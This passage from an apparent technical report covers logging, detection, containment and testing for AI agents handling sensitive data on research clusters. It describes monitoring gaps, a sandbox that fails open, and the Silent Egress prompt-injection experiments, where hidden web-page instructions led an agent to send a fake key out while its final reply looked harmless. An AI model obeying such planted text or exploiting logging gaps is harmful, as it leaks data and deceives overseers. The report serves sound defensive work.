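The two auditd results may differ because the studies tested it differently. Sekar and colleagues tuned auditd for the best performance they could, and auditd made the benchmarks wait until it could keep up. Houssel and colleagues ran SPADE with its default settings and counted what reached the end of SPADE's processing, so the losses may have occurred after auditd. Either way, an administrator should not assume that a busy node's log is complete just because auditd is running.

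The overhead figures for the two agent monitors are less certain than their decimal places suggest. AgentSight's largest overhead, 4.9%, is 1.1 seconds on a task of about 23 seconds, and a model's reply time can easily vary by that much. In one of Bao and colleagues' tests, a version of AgentLoupe with labelling turned off appeared to make the task slightly faster. Both monitors probably add little enough overhead for interactive work, but the tests don't show how complete their records would be on a crowded login node.

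Ordinary research jobs are often easier to log than these benchmarks. Sysdig kept up with most of a software build because the build spent its time computing and made relatively few system calls. A long simulation should behave similarly. An agent that unpacks thousands of small files is closer to the difficult cases.

Limiting detailed tracing to the agent's container reduces processor overhead. In Houssel and colleagues' program-start test, attaching the tracer to one container added 0.45% to processor time, compared with 1.66% when the tool recorded everything and filtered afterwards. Attaching to a single container requires Linux 6.0 or later. A centre with an older kernel would have to filter inside the tracing program, which added 0.85% in the same test.

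Session recording adds little overhead by comparison. Campbell found that 13 ordinary commands over SSH took 43.03 seconds with NERSC's modified server, 0.6% longer than the 42.78 seconds with the standard one. The modified server was then running on about 350 hosts that together handled 52,000 logins a day.

### Keeping the record intact

An agent with an ordinary account cannot rewrite a kernel log, but a local log is still vulnerable to a failed disk or to someone who gains administrator rights. Sending records to another machine protects them from both. That machine should accept new records and refuse any change to old ones.

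Records are exposed while they wait in memory. Across seven benchmarks, Sekar and colleagues found an average of about 35,000 records waiting in sysdig on one core, and 426 in eAudit. Mishra and Sekar found in *Sealing the Window* that eAudit could still hold records for several seconds on a quiet machine. Their extension, WinSeal, cuts the wait to under 10 milliseconds and sends records directly to a locked-down server. It brings the total overhead to 9.5% on demanding benchmarks.

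WinSeal can also give each record a code that reveals later changes, though this raises the overhead to 15%. The code depends on the record's sequence number, so staff can still check the rest of a log after a few records go missing. This helps most during a network outage, when records accumulate on the node. The codes cannot restore deleted records.

Ordinary log forwarding gives most of the protection when an agent lacks administrator rights. But when an agent controls its own virtual machine, as in Nagashima's KVM-Agent, the host's kernel doesn't directly record the programs running inside that machine, so the machine has to forward its own records immediately. A network log kept outside the virtual machine is then more trustworthy than those records.

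Tool-call logs need protection even when the agent has few rights. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes hash-chained records, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every link after it. Whoever controls the log could still rebuild the whole chain, so the centre should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to another machine or, better, copy the log there as the client writes it. A chain also cannot show that the client recorded an action truthfully, but comparing the log with kernel records can.

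Logging software can also stop without anyone noticing. Campbell's modified server sends regular heartbeat messages, which help staff distinguish an idle machine from a broken logger. It is designed to lose security data rather than interrupt a user. That is reasonable for a service with thousands of users, but a project with patient records might prefer to pause the agent until logging resumes.

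### Privacy, captured secrets and retention

Logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's work also capture private material. Two US supercomputing centres faced this problem before AI agents were in use. At one of them, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), security chief Slagell wrote a policy under which staff monitor all user activity on the clusters, including encrypted SSH sessions. NCSA justified this by reporting that 25% of its security incidents came from stolen credentials. The policy promises to notify users periodically that they are being monitored.

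NERSC's notice warns users more bluntly that the centre records most of their keystrokes and anything its systems display on their screens, and that it cannot always filter out passwords. If a user connects from NERSC to another institution, the recording includes that session too. NERSC encrypts the records in transit and keeps them on security systems that very few people can use. Campbell adds that each major group at the centre could take part in the design and code review. Each site chooses whether the software records login passwords, and staff must rebuild the software to change that choice.

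Agents put more sensitive material into logs than most people do when they type commands. A tool-call log contains whatever the agent's commands printed, which may include rows of patient data. AgentSight and AgentLoupe capture the model traffic, including the file contents in it. If an agent passes an access key in a command, the key also appears in the program-start record.

Storing keys in a separate proxy keeps the most dangerous secrets out of the logs. Filters can catch some of the rest, and staff should replace any key they find in a log. The log server needs the same protection as the most sensitive project that sends records to it. For a trusted research environment, that normally means keeping the server inside the environment, because forwarding full tool-call logs to an outside service would itself send patient data out.

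Under its retention rule, NCSA discards most recorded SSH input, output and file transfers after about four weeks unless staff suspect misuse, but may keep summary records (network flows, logins and process accounting) for longer. This limits the private material in storage. However, if a leak comes to light after three months, investigators can see that an account was active and which machines it contacted, but not most of what was typed.

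Keeping program-start records for longer would fill much of that gap and take little storage. If 100 agents each start 10,000 programs a day and each record takes one kilobyte, they produce 365 gigabytes of records a year. Sekar and colleagues estimate that full system-call logging with sysdig can produce over 400 gigabytes a day on a single host. A centre could therefore keep program-start records for a year and delete full traces and tool-call logs after a few weeks, with longer retention for any project whose data would still be sensitive by the time someone discovered a leak.

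## Using logs to detect and contain a leak

Logs limit a leak only if someone or something acts on them while data is still leaving. The response is a chain of five steps, and the delays add up. In this illustrative case they come to 20 minutes:

| Step | What happens | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The kernel and the proxy log the activity | Under 1 second |
| Delivery | The node sends its records to the log server in batches | 30 seconds |
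| Alert | A detection rule runs once a minute | Up to 1 minute |
| Decision | A staff member reads the alert and checks other logs | 15 minutes |
| Containment | The staff member stops the process, cancels its jobs and revokes its keys | 3.5 minutes |

The decision takes the longest, even with a staff member on duty. If nobody is on duty overnight, a 5 p.m. alert may go unanswered until 9 a.m.

Recording can be slower than the table suggests, because some proxies log a connection only when it closes. A long upload may therefore finish before it appears in the log. For destinations that accept uploads, the proxy should log the start of each connection and add running totals while it stays open.

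### How much can leave before containment

The amount of data that can leave is at most the transfer rate multiplied by the time between the start of the leak and its containment:

loss ≤ *r* × *T*

The table applies this to a fast research link and to a connection limited to 5 megabits per second. Two seconds is a plausible time for automatic containment, and 16 hours represents a night when no one is monitoring the system.

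| Transfer rate | 2 seconds | 20 minutes | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 2.5 GB | 1.5 TB | 72 TB |
| 5 megabits per second | 1.25 MB | 750 MB | 36 GB |

In the 20-minute case, the rate limit cuts the possible loss by a factor of 2,000 without any improvement in detection. It slows an agent only slightly. The fifty-request session described earlier, which sent about 14 MB, would spend 22 seconds sending data. If the centre also sets a daily volume cap, the loss that day cannot exceed the cap.

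Small datasets can leave too quickly for staff to intervene. At 5 megabits per second, 10 MB of patient records would take 16 seconds, and a 4 KB access key would take less than a hundredth of a second. Protecting the records requires automatic containment or a check before the command runs. Ending the exposure from a leaked key requires revoking it. Stopping the agent is not enough, because *T* then runs until every service rejects the key, and *r* is the speed of the thief's connection.

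### Joining the records

Much of a 15-minute decision can go on collecting evidence from separate logs. A log server can do this in advance by joining records that share a time, account, process or job number. Suppose the genomics group's agent runs in a batch job, and the logs contain these records:

| Time | Log | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Scheduler | Job 5120 starts on node 17 under the account `lee-agent` |
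| 14:02:10 | Program starts | Process 4410 in job 5120 runs `python compare.py` |
| 14:02:11 | File tracing | Process 4410 opens the patients' variant file |
| 14:02:14 | Connection tracing | Process 4410 connects to the proxy from port 50312 |
| 14:02:30 | Proxy | Node 17, port 50312, has sent 9 MB to the model endpoint |

Each record looks ordinary on its own. The group expects the job, the script's name fits the task, the agent is allowed to read the file, and the allowlist includes the endpoint. Together, the records show that a single Python process opened patient data and then sent 9 MB to the model provider, although the agent's client normally handles model traffic. Someone should look at this immediately, but it isn't proof of a leak, because none of the records shows what the upload contained.

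The port number links the proxy's entry to the process, and the job number leads to the account and the researcher responsible for it. These links break easily. Linux reuses process numbers, so the log server should also match the node and the time the process started. All the machines need a common time source, because if the proxy's clock ran 20 seconds slow, the upload would seem to finish before the script opened the file. Kernel records don't normally include the scheduler's job number, so the monitoring software has to add it. Work on a login node has no job number, so investigators need a separate agent account and the chain of parent processes to trace it to the researcher.

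Even when the logs are complete and joined, they don't record the task the researcher set. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads one project's data while debugging a job in another. If the researcher belongs to both projects, the file permissions allow this access and the logs contain only authorized activity. To recognize the problem, the centre needs a record of what the task covered.

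*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a cluster monitoring system that adds this information. Each agent gets a profile of permitted files, destinations, tools, running time and data volume, tied to its Slurm job number. AEGIS compares the kernel's records with the profile at regular intervals. The user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model infer it from the task description. A narrow profile is hard to write for exploratory research, which the paper lists as an open question. A template that permits only the project's own directories would still catch the cross-project read, without anyone having to predict which files the agent needs.

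A leak can also involve several agents, none of which does anything unusual on its own. To detect this, AEGIS raises an alert when one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards. Collaborators' agents may do this routinely in a shared project directory, so a centre would probably want to restrict the alert to files that cross project boundaries.

### Why most alerts are false

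Malicious commands are so rare that even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. For example, suppose agents at a computing centre run 2,000,000 commands a day, 20 of them malicious. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious commands and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise about 2,018 alerts a day. Only 18 of those, fewer than one in 100, would be real. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take 168 hours a day, which is the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

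The centre could require a second sign of trouble, such as the proxy refusing a connection from the same process. Suppose that a refusal accompanies 80% of malicious alerts and 1% of benign ones, and that refusals are independent of the detector's results.

| Rule | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Malicious commands caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 18 | About 2,000 | 0.9% | 90% |
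| Detector and a refused connection | About 14 | About 20 | 42% | 72% |

One person could check the remaining 34 alerts in under three hours. But the combined rule only catches activity that includes a refused connection, which the allowlist has already stopped. It misses leaks to a permitted destination, such as the model endpoint, because they cause no refusal. The centre should use refusals to decide which alerts to read first, and keep a separate rule for permitted destinations. That rule could look for a process that opens a sensitive file and then makes an unusually large upload.

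The independence assumption is also doubtful. An agent installing unfamiliar software tends to run odd commands and try unlisted hosts, so false alarms and refused connections will often occur together. If refused connections accompanied 10% of the false alarms, 200 false alarms would remain and about 7% of the remaining alerts would be real. Grouping alerts by agent session is safer because it discards no alerts. If the 2,000 false alarms came from 100 sessions, staff would have about 100 cases to review.

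More specific signals also help detect misuse. *The National Research Platform* (Weitzel, Graves and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared cluster of more than 420 nodes where intruders had run cryptocurrency miners through poorly secured notebook servers. The first alerts flagged overloaded nodes, but these were often doing legitimate work, so the operators switched to Falco, an open-source detection tool that records each command with its arguments, parent processes and container.

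### Measured detection rates

Few studies published in 2025 and 2026 measure how well malicious commands or exfiltration are detected on research systems. Li wrote in July 2026 that such measurements were still missing and announced a benchmark, TaskBound, to provide some. Operational accounts such as Weitzel and colleagues' and *Caging the Agents* give no detection rates. *Caging the Agents* covers 90 days with nine healthcare agents, during which an auditing agent found four serious problems and fixed them the same day through automated procedures. All four involved exposed keys or loose file permissions, and a badly stored key is much easier to find than a leak in progress.

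AEGIS comes closest to a direct measurement. Li and colleagues report that it detected all four classes of attack they implemented, with a median delay of under a second when it checked agents every second, and raised no false alarms on the harmless workflows they tried. The profiles alone caught 75%, and catching the rest required patterns of known attacks, so 75% is probably the better guide to how well it would detect unfamiliar attacks. The absence of false alarms is encouraging but hard to generalise to a whole centre. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

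Studies outside research computing give a rough idea of what else to expect. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tests a two-stage check on recordings of agents doing office work. Simple rules first select risky actions, such as an outbound transfer after the agent has read sensitive data. A language model then examines each selected action and what led up to it. In live use, both stages run before the action does, so a correct verdict prevents the loss.

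The test had 149 runs, 81 of them harmful. The check flagged 72.8% of the harmful runs and 5.9% of the harmless ones. Having the model examine every action raised detection to 81.5%, but doubled the false alarms to 11.8% and more than tripled the text processing. The same design caught only 37% before Zhang and colleagues refined its rules and instructions on examples of its mistakes. In a separate simulation, an outside agent tried to get a group of agents to disclose a stored key, and the check flagged every attack run.

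More than half of the runs in the main test were harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary use. If 10 out of 10,000 agent sessions a day were harmful, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 7 true alerts and 590 false ones. The false-alarm rate may also differ in practice, since it was 24.2% in an earlier validation round with 33 harmless runs. A centre that adopts this approach for sensitive projects should keep the auditing model on site, like the log server, because the model reads the same records.

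*SENTINEL* (Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports the result for individual commands that is closest to the example's 0.1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, its detector caught 81.8% of malicious Windows commands, which in the illustrative centre would mean about 16 true alerts a day among some 2,000 false ones. However, the validation set had only about 990 harmless commands, so 0.1% amounts to a single false alarm. Shoeb and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not validated the detector on the volume of records a large organization produces. Most research clusters run Linux, for which they say there is no comparable set of labelled commands.

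Their results also show that overall accuracy can be misleading. One standard language model classified 99.29% of the validation commands correctly but detected only 58% of the malicious commands in a balanced test based on a real espionage campaign. If 20 of 2,000,000 commands were malicious, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.999% accurate.

Two further results show that performance depends on the system under test. *CARE* (2026), which checks agents' shell commands before they run, detected 89% of 65 dangerous Bash commands and between 85% and 100% of the versions adapted for three other shells. *HIDBench* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as intrusion detectors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 1.407% of harmless events in a set of Windows records. At that rate, 2,000,000 harmless events would produce about 28,000 false alerts. Newer models may do better,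 but a centre should measure the false-alert rate on its own logs before connecting any detector to automatic containment.

After a leak, staff also need to know when it began and how much data left. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of how well AI systems can estimate both from network and system logs. An answer counts as correct if the start time is within five minutes and the volume within 10 GB. The design has no results yet. The volume tolerance suits the large ransomware attack that the test imitates, but 10 GB is a thousand times the size of the patient records in the earlier example.

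### Stopping the agent

The right response to an alert depends on how likely the alert is to be real and how much damage a mistaken response would do. AEGIS slows the job for a minor violation, withdraws access for a moderate one, suspends the job for a severe one, and ends the job and revokes its credentials for a critical one. Slowing the job does little against exfiltration unless it also slows the job's network traffic.

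When staff suspect a leak, cutting off the job's outside connections is often the best first step. It stops the transfer while local computation continues, and staff can quickly restore the connections after a false alarm. An agent that relies on a cloud model also stops choosing new actions, although commands it has already started keep running. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025) sets out a computing centre's similar aim of continuously monitoring outbound traffic and promptly revoking access from specific nodes or jobs.

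The next step is to suspend the job, which keeps the contents of memory available as evidence. Software can do this quickly. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) reports a vendor's test on a single workstation in which pausing all 16 processes of a parallel job took 3.2 seconds, and the job later resumed. Killing one process took 54 milliseconds. If the alert was false, ending a job does more damage than suspending it, because a simulation that saves its state every six hours could lose nearly six hours of work.

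With the combined rule in the illustrative centre, automatic disconnection would interrupt the connections of about 20 harmless commands a day, which is tolerable if staff can restore them within minutes. Ending the job each time could destroy the work of up to 20 researchers a day, so a person should make that decision unless the evidence is much stronger.

Stopping one process may leave other work running. Staff should use the joined records to find jobs the agent has queued, programs it has started on other nodes and scripts it has left in shared directories. They should also replace every key the agent could read, unless a complete file trace shows which ones it opened.

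Software that can stop jobs and revoke keys is a valuable target for attackers. The audit agent in *Caging the Agents* can log in to all nine machines in its fleet, which the paper acknowledges makes it the most attractive target. The agent cannot alter the log of its own actions, and the paper suggests giving detection and repair to separately authorized systems. A research centre could separate them by letting the detector request only a few fixed actions, such as disconnecting or suspending a named job, and having another service check and carry out each request.

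## Checking that the controls are enforced

A centre has to test both controls deliberately, because users may not notice when they fail. Researchers soon complain if an allowlist blocks a site they need, but not if it lets too much through. An agent also carries on working normally after its node stops sending log records.

### What NIST requires

NIST's cluster overlay adapts the agency's general catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). In release 5.1, control SC-7(10) requires an organization to prevent the exfiltration of information and to conduct exfiltration tests at a frequency it sets. The control also covers unintentional exfiltration, so it applies to an agent that uploads a file to an outside conversion service with no attacker involved.

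NIST lists ways to prevent exfiltration, such as disconnecting external network interfaces except when they are needed and comparing traffic with the expected volume and type. It does not define an exfiltration test or set a minimum frequency for testing, so a centre that tested one login node every few years could arguably claim to meet the wording.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies SC-7(10) to companies that develop advanced AI models. The standard is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026 and published online in May, and is meant to protect models against the most capable state attackers. It repeats NIST's text and adds a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights, so that stealing a model would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. It fills in blanks that NIST left in several other controls, but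 does not specify how often to test this one.

The hardware limit works only if the protected data is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls when it isn't. A research centre's 2 TB dataset might be large enough, but access keys and small sets of patient records are not, so the centre depends much more on the allowlist, and on testing it, to protect them.

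### Checking a closed workspace

The Alan Turing Institute's *Security evaluation checklist* contains manual tests for its Data Safe Haven, the software it uses to build TREs. To check that a workspace cannot reach the internet, a tester does the following:

1. Log in to the workspace as an ordinary researcher.
2. Try to open an outside site in a browser.
3. Try to reach it with curl, a command-line program for web requests.
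4. Try to look up its address with nslookup, a command-line program for DNS queries.
5. Save a screenshot of each attempt. All three must fail.

Another test checks package installation in a Tier 3 workspace, which permits only approved packages. The tester must be able to install a package on the approved list and unable to install one that is not. Testing both is more informative than testing only the unapproved package, because a broken network would also make that install fail.

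A working DNS restriction can make all three internet tests fail even if the firewall is never tested, because the browser and curl don't try to connect when the name lookup fails. A fourth attempt, to the IP address of a server that the centre owns, would test the firewall separately.

An older version of the Alan Turing Institute's *Security evaluation checklist* included some useful steps that the newer one lacks. The tester read the outbound network rules to confirm that one rule denied all internet traffic and no higher-priority rule overrode it. A user with access to two project environments tried to connect from one to the other, and the attempt had to fail. An administrator's machine had to be able to download system updates but not open an unapproved website. The newer checklist still states that environments are isolated from one another, but has no step to test this.

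The Alan Turing Institute describes its checklist as an example, not a template, and an operator that hosts agents would need to extend it. The checklist has no test for a model endpoint. If an operator adds one to the allowlist, the tester should confirm that the endpoint works and that the change did not open any other destination. The checklist also has no step for checking whether the failed connections produced log records.

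### A sandbox that fails open

GitLab, a platform for storing code and running automated jobs, lets agents carry out tasks called flows. A machine called a runner executes each flow, normally inside a sandbox based on Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime. By default, the sandbox limits a flow's connections to local addresses, the organization's GitLab site and GitLab's agent service.

The sandbox can start only if the container image includes the runtime and the job has the operating-system rights to create isolated environments. If either condition is not met, the flow still runs by default, according to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*. GitLab prints a warning in the job log, but the network rules do not apply, and the agent can reach any destination that the runner can.

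GitLab made this choice so that work continues when the sandbox is unavailable. That is defensible for a project with public code and no valuable keys, but not for one with patient records. The warning also offers little protection, because people seldom read the log of a job that succeeded.

NIST's control SC-7(18), "fail secure", requires that the failure of a boundary protection device, such as a firewall or gateway, not lead to an unauthorized release of information. For an agent sandbox, this means that if such a device fails, data should stop flowing out.

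GitLab 19.6 added a setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", that makes a job fail with an error if it cannot start the sandbox. An administrator turns the setting on, and individual projects cannot turn it off. However, GitLab does not guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container image or setup script, because the requirement relies on software inside the job. GitLab also recommends restricting outbound traffic with a firewall on the runner or a Kubernetes network policy, either of which still applies if the sandbox fails.

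GitLab has also published a guide to testing the sandbox with a flow that prints its own evidence, and warns that "A flow can run fine and still be unprotected." An ordinary job log already contains some of this evidence, since it shows the permitted domains and file restrictions, followed by a check that the sandbox can start. GitLab adds a project's extra domains to the administrator's list in flexible mode but ignores them in strict mode, so an administrator who has confused the two modes can find the mistake by comparing the printed list with the intended one.

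A connection test is still needed to show how the network behaves, because the printed list shows only which rules the sandbox received. Evidence from one flow applies only to the container image and runner that flow used. A test inside the sandbox also doesn't cover a project's setup commands, which GitLab runs before the sandbox starts, with the user's access tokens available. GitLab advises keeping the setup script short and requiring a security reviewer to approve changes to it. A firewall on the runner limits where the setup commands can connect.

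A successful test also does not mean that the permitted destinations are safe. GitLab's optional list of recommended domains has more than 100 entries, including a wildcard for Amazon's S3 storage, and GitLab warns that someone could use these domains to exfiltrate data. A sandbox that enforces this list would still allow uploads to many outside accounts.

### Testing a check that runs before each command

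The University of Southern California's computing centre tests a control inside the agent client. A checking script, part of a set of safeguards the centre calls a harness, reads each shell or file action the agent proposes and blocks it, allows it or asks the user. The script writes every decision to an audit log. Its decisions can depend on context. For example, it can block a heavy computation on a login node and tell the agent to move it into a scheduled job. It also blocks destructive commands aimed at another group's directory, even if the file permissions would allow them.

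USC CARC tested the script in two stages. First, an automated program fed it hundreds of manufactured tool calls and compared each result with the expected one. The program never executed the commands, so the team could safely include destructive ones. A centre can rerun tests of this kind after every change to the rules. The team then tried the agents on the cluster in over sixty real scenarios during a maintenance window, and adjusted the rules in response.

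Both stages are necessary. The manufactured calls test the script's decisions but not whether the client always runs the script and enforces its decisions. The scenarios on the cluster test the whole arrangement, though only for the clients and situations the team tried.

USC CARC does not report how many scenarios failed. Since the team used the results to tune the rules, the same scenarios also can't serve as an independent measure of how well the rules work. For that, the centre would need new scenarios, and a fairly large number of them. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of passing 60 randomly chosen scenarios in a row would be

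0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%.

Sixty clean passes would therefore rule out a failure rate above about 5%, with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 2%.

Neither stage tests what a program does after the client starts it, such as a Python script that later opens an outside connection. Users can also install their own copy of the Codex client. USC CARC acknowledges that a firm boundary also needs network and credential controls, and those need separate tests.

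### A matrix of starting points and destinations

On a cluster, the same connection may succeed or fail depending on where it starts. The scheduler starts batch jobs outside the agent's session, a notebook server may not use the proxy settings from the researcher's shell, and a container can share its node's network or have its own. A test matrix lists the expected result for every pair of starting point and destination.

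The following matrix is for an example centre where agents run on the login node or in containers, so only those two starting points need access to the model endpoint.

| Starting point | Model endpoint | Internal package mirror | Unlisted website | Unlisted numeric address | Outside DNS server | Data transfer node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login node | Permit | Permit | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
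| Compute node, interactive session | Refuse | Permit | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Batch job | Refuse | Permit | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Notebook on a compute node | Refuse | Permit | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Agent's container | Permit | Permit | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The matrix has 5 × 6 = 30 cells. A connection should succeed in 7 of them and be refused in the other 23. Testing only the login node covers 6 cells, or 20%.

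A serious fault can appear only in the other 24 cells. Suppose an administrator gives the compute nodes a route to the internet for a software update and forgets to remove it. Interactive sessions, batch jobs and notebooks can then reach the model endpoint, the unlisted website, the unlisted address and the outside DNS server. That makes 12 cells wrong, none of them in the login node's row.

For the unlisted destinations, the centre should use servers it owns, so that it can see what arrives. Staff run each test under an agent account, because a researcher's own account may have different network access. They send a short unique label and no research data:

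1. Confirm from an unrestricted machine that the test server is working.
2. Send the labelled request from the starting point and note the result.
3. Find the matching entry in the proxy or firewall log.
4. Check whether the label reached the test server.

An error message on the agent's side is not enough evidence. If the connection should fail, the possible results are as follows:

| Result for the program | Refusal in the log | Label at the test server | Conclusion |
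|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Yes | No | The control worked |
| Error | No | No | Something else stopped the request, or the log is incomplete |
| Error | Yes or no | Yes | Data left, although the program received no usable reply |
| Success | Yes or no | Yes | The control failed |

The third result is easy to miss because the person running the test sees only an error. For destinations the centre does not own, such as the model endpoint, staff have to rely on the first two columns.

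Tests of permitted requests need a log check too. For example, *verification testing*, an online set of test procedures for agents, requires an allowed request to succeed and the traffic log to contain a matching "Allow" entry. A centre that logs only refusals would have no record of data sent to a permitted destination.

Some cells need more than one request. If the package mirror permits only approved downloads, staff should request an approved package, request an unapproved one and attempt an upload. If the model endpoint accepts only the agent client's traffic, staff should also send it a request from another program. These tests use fixed requests and no language model, so their results, unlike those of trials with injected agents, don't depend on how an agent behaves.

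At two minutes a cell, a person could complete the matrix in an hour. A script would be much faster, which makes it practical to test more than one node of each kind. But if 5 of a cluster's 500 compute nodes have the wrong firewall rules, a random sample of 10 has only about a 10% chance of including one of them. The centre should therefore run a short version of the test on every node, perhaps as part of the scheduler's existing health check.

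### Following a marked command through the logs

To test logging, staff run a harmless command with a unique label from each of the five starting points, then look for the label on the log server. For example:

```bash
/bin/echo logtest-batch-0412
```

The full path is necessary because Bash has a built-in `echo` that runs inside the shell without starting a program. A plain `echo` would therefore leave no program-start record even if the logging worked.

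The expected records differ by starting point:

| Starting point | Record that should arrive | Detail to check |
|---|---|---|
| Login node | Program start, and a tool-call entry if an agent ran the command | The agent's account, not only the researcher's |
| Compute node, interactive session | Program start | The correct node name and time |
| Batch job | Program start and scheduler entry | The same job number in both |
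| Notebook | The cell's code, if the centre records it | Whether the label appears when the cell starts no new program |
| Container | Program start | The container's identity and the responsible account |

Staff should run the label in the notebook twice, once as ordinary Python code and once as a separate program. If only the separate program appears in the logs, program-start logging works but the centre has no record of the notebook's code, so it should log each cell or require script files.

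Staff should look up the label on the log server itself, because a record on the node shows that the kernel captured the command but not that the record reached a place the agent cannot alter. They should also check that each refused connection from the matrix can be traced to the agent account that made the request. NIST's control SC-7(9) requires organizations to record the internal users associated with outgoing traffic denied as a threat to other systems, and the same information is useful when exfiltration is suspected.

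Timing the alert requires a detection rule that matches the test label. It also requires noting when the command ran, when its record arrived and when the alert reached the person on duty. In the earlier 20-minute example, where the detection rule ran once a minute, the alert should appear within about 91 seconds.

One quick result proves little, because the command may have run just before the rule did. Ten tests at random times have a 94% chance of including at least one in the slowest quarter of the minute. The centre should plan around the slowest result, not the average, and run some tests at night to find out whether anyone reads the alert before morning.

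Staff can also test whether the logger keeps up with a busy node, which a single marked command does not show. They can run 10,000 consecutively numbered commands under heavy load, then count the records. If 9,940 arrive, the system lost 0.6%, and staff can tell from the missing numbers whether the losses came in one burst. A burst might mean that the memory buffer overflowed, which a larger buffer or fewer detailed rules could prevent.

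These tests measure delivery and speed but not detection quality, because a rule written to match a known label will always catch it.

### When to repeat the tests

NIST leaves the test frequency to each organization, so the centre needs another basis for choosing it. If a control can break at any time and only a test would reveal the fault, the fault lasts on average half the interval between tests before it is found. That is six months for an annual test and 12 hours for a daily one. Automated connection tests take so little effort that the centre can run them every day, but tests that involve staff or interrupt services have to be less frequent.

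A reasonable schedule for a centre with sensitive data would be:

| When | What to test |
|---|---|
| Each time a node starts | One permitted destination, one refused destination and one marked command |
| Every day | All 30 cells and a marked command from each starting point |
| After a change to the network, scheduler, container images, logging or agent client | The same tests, before agents resume work |
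| Before a sensitive project starts | The project's own allowlist, from every starting point it will use |
| Every three months | Failure of the proxy, sandbox and logger, and the response to an alert outside working hours |

Software updates can change a control without anyone editing the allowlist. GitLab's sandbox became generally available in version 18.8, and GitLab then added project network rules in 18.10, central controls in 18.11 and the setting that stops unprotected flows in 19.6. Test results from an earlier version may therefore no longer hold. GitLab also reads a project's settings only from its default branch, the main version of the code, so a test run before new settings are merged into that branch would check the old ones.

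Staff should run the quarterly failure tests on a node with no research data or active users. They stop the proxy and confirm that outside connections fail instead of taking another route. They make the sandbox unavailable and confirm that the agent does not start. They also stop the logger and check that someone receives an alert about the missing records. A maintenance window is a good time for these tests, and USC CARC ran its scenarios during one.

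If a test finds an open connection, the centre should pause agents on sensitive projects until it has fixed the fault and repeated the test. Staff also need to check whether any data left through the connection before it was closed. If the results for each cell are dated, they can start from the last test that cell passed. Daily testing therefore limits the search to about a day of records.

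## Experiments and incidents with AI agents

Connection tests with fixed requests show whether a control works, but not how often an agent would try to send data out. To study that, researchers give an agent a made-up secret and a web page with hidden instructions, then check whether the agent sends the secret out. Most of these experiments measure the model's behaviour and include no network controls. Two experiments from 2026 did include an allowlist, but they used small simulated systems, which differ from a research cluster in ways that affect the results.

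### Silent Egress

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran an agent entirely on their own equipment, using qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. The user always asked the agent to summarize a web page. The software automatically fetched the page and put its text in the prompt, next to a made-up access key. The page contained an instruction for the agent to send the key to a server the researchers controlled, which recorded every request it received.

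The researchers tested four positions for the instruction on the page, two ways of delivering the page, and two versions of the instruction, one asking for the key in a single request and the other spreading it over several. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. The agent contacted the server in 423 of these runs (88.1%). It never did so in 120 control runs with harmless pages, so the instructions clearly caused the contact.

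In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final reply looked harmless, so a researcher who read only that reply would not have noticed the attack. This is a good reason to keep network logs outside the agent's conversation.

The 88.1% counts contacts with the server, whether or not they carried the key. Lan and colleagues' rates for each arrangement convert to these counts:

| Instruction | Runs | Agent contacted the server | First request contained secret data |
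|---|---|---|---|
| Send the key in one request | 240 | 238 (99%) | 232 (97%) |
| Spread it over several requests | 240 | 185 (77%) | 63 (26%) |
| Both | 480 | 423 (88%) | 295 (61%) |

Later requests may have carried data in some of the other runs. A second measure, Leak@3, should show this, because it counts runs with secret data anywhere in the first three requests. But for the runs with several requests, Leak@3 is 15.8%, while Leak@1, which covers only the first request, is 26.3%. Under the paper's definition, Leak@3 cannot be lower than Leak@1, because a run that leaks in its first request has also leaked within its first three. At least one figure must be wrong or follow a different definition. Lan and colleagues also define a rate for complete transfers but give no result for it.

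The experiment shows that this agent nearly always revealed the key when asked for it in one request, but does not show how much it revealed over several requests.

### What zero leaks in 30 runs means

Lan and colleagues then tested defences on a single-request arrangement that had leaked in every run. Each condition had 30 runs:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to contact the server | Runs in which a request arrived |
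|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Security instructions in the prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Both prompt defences | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious destinations | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words associated with keys | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

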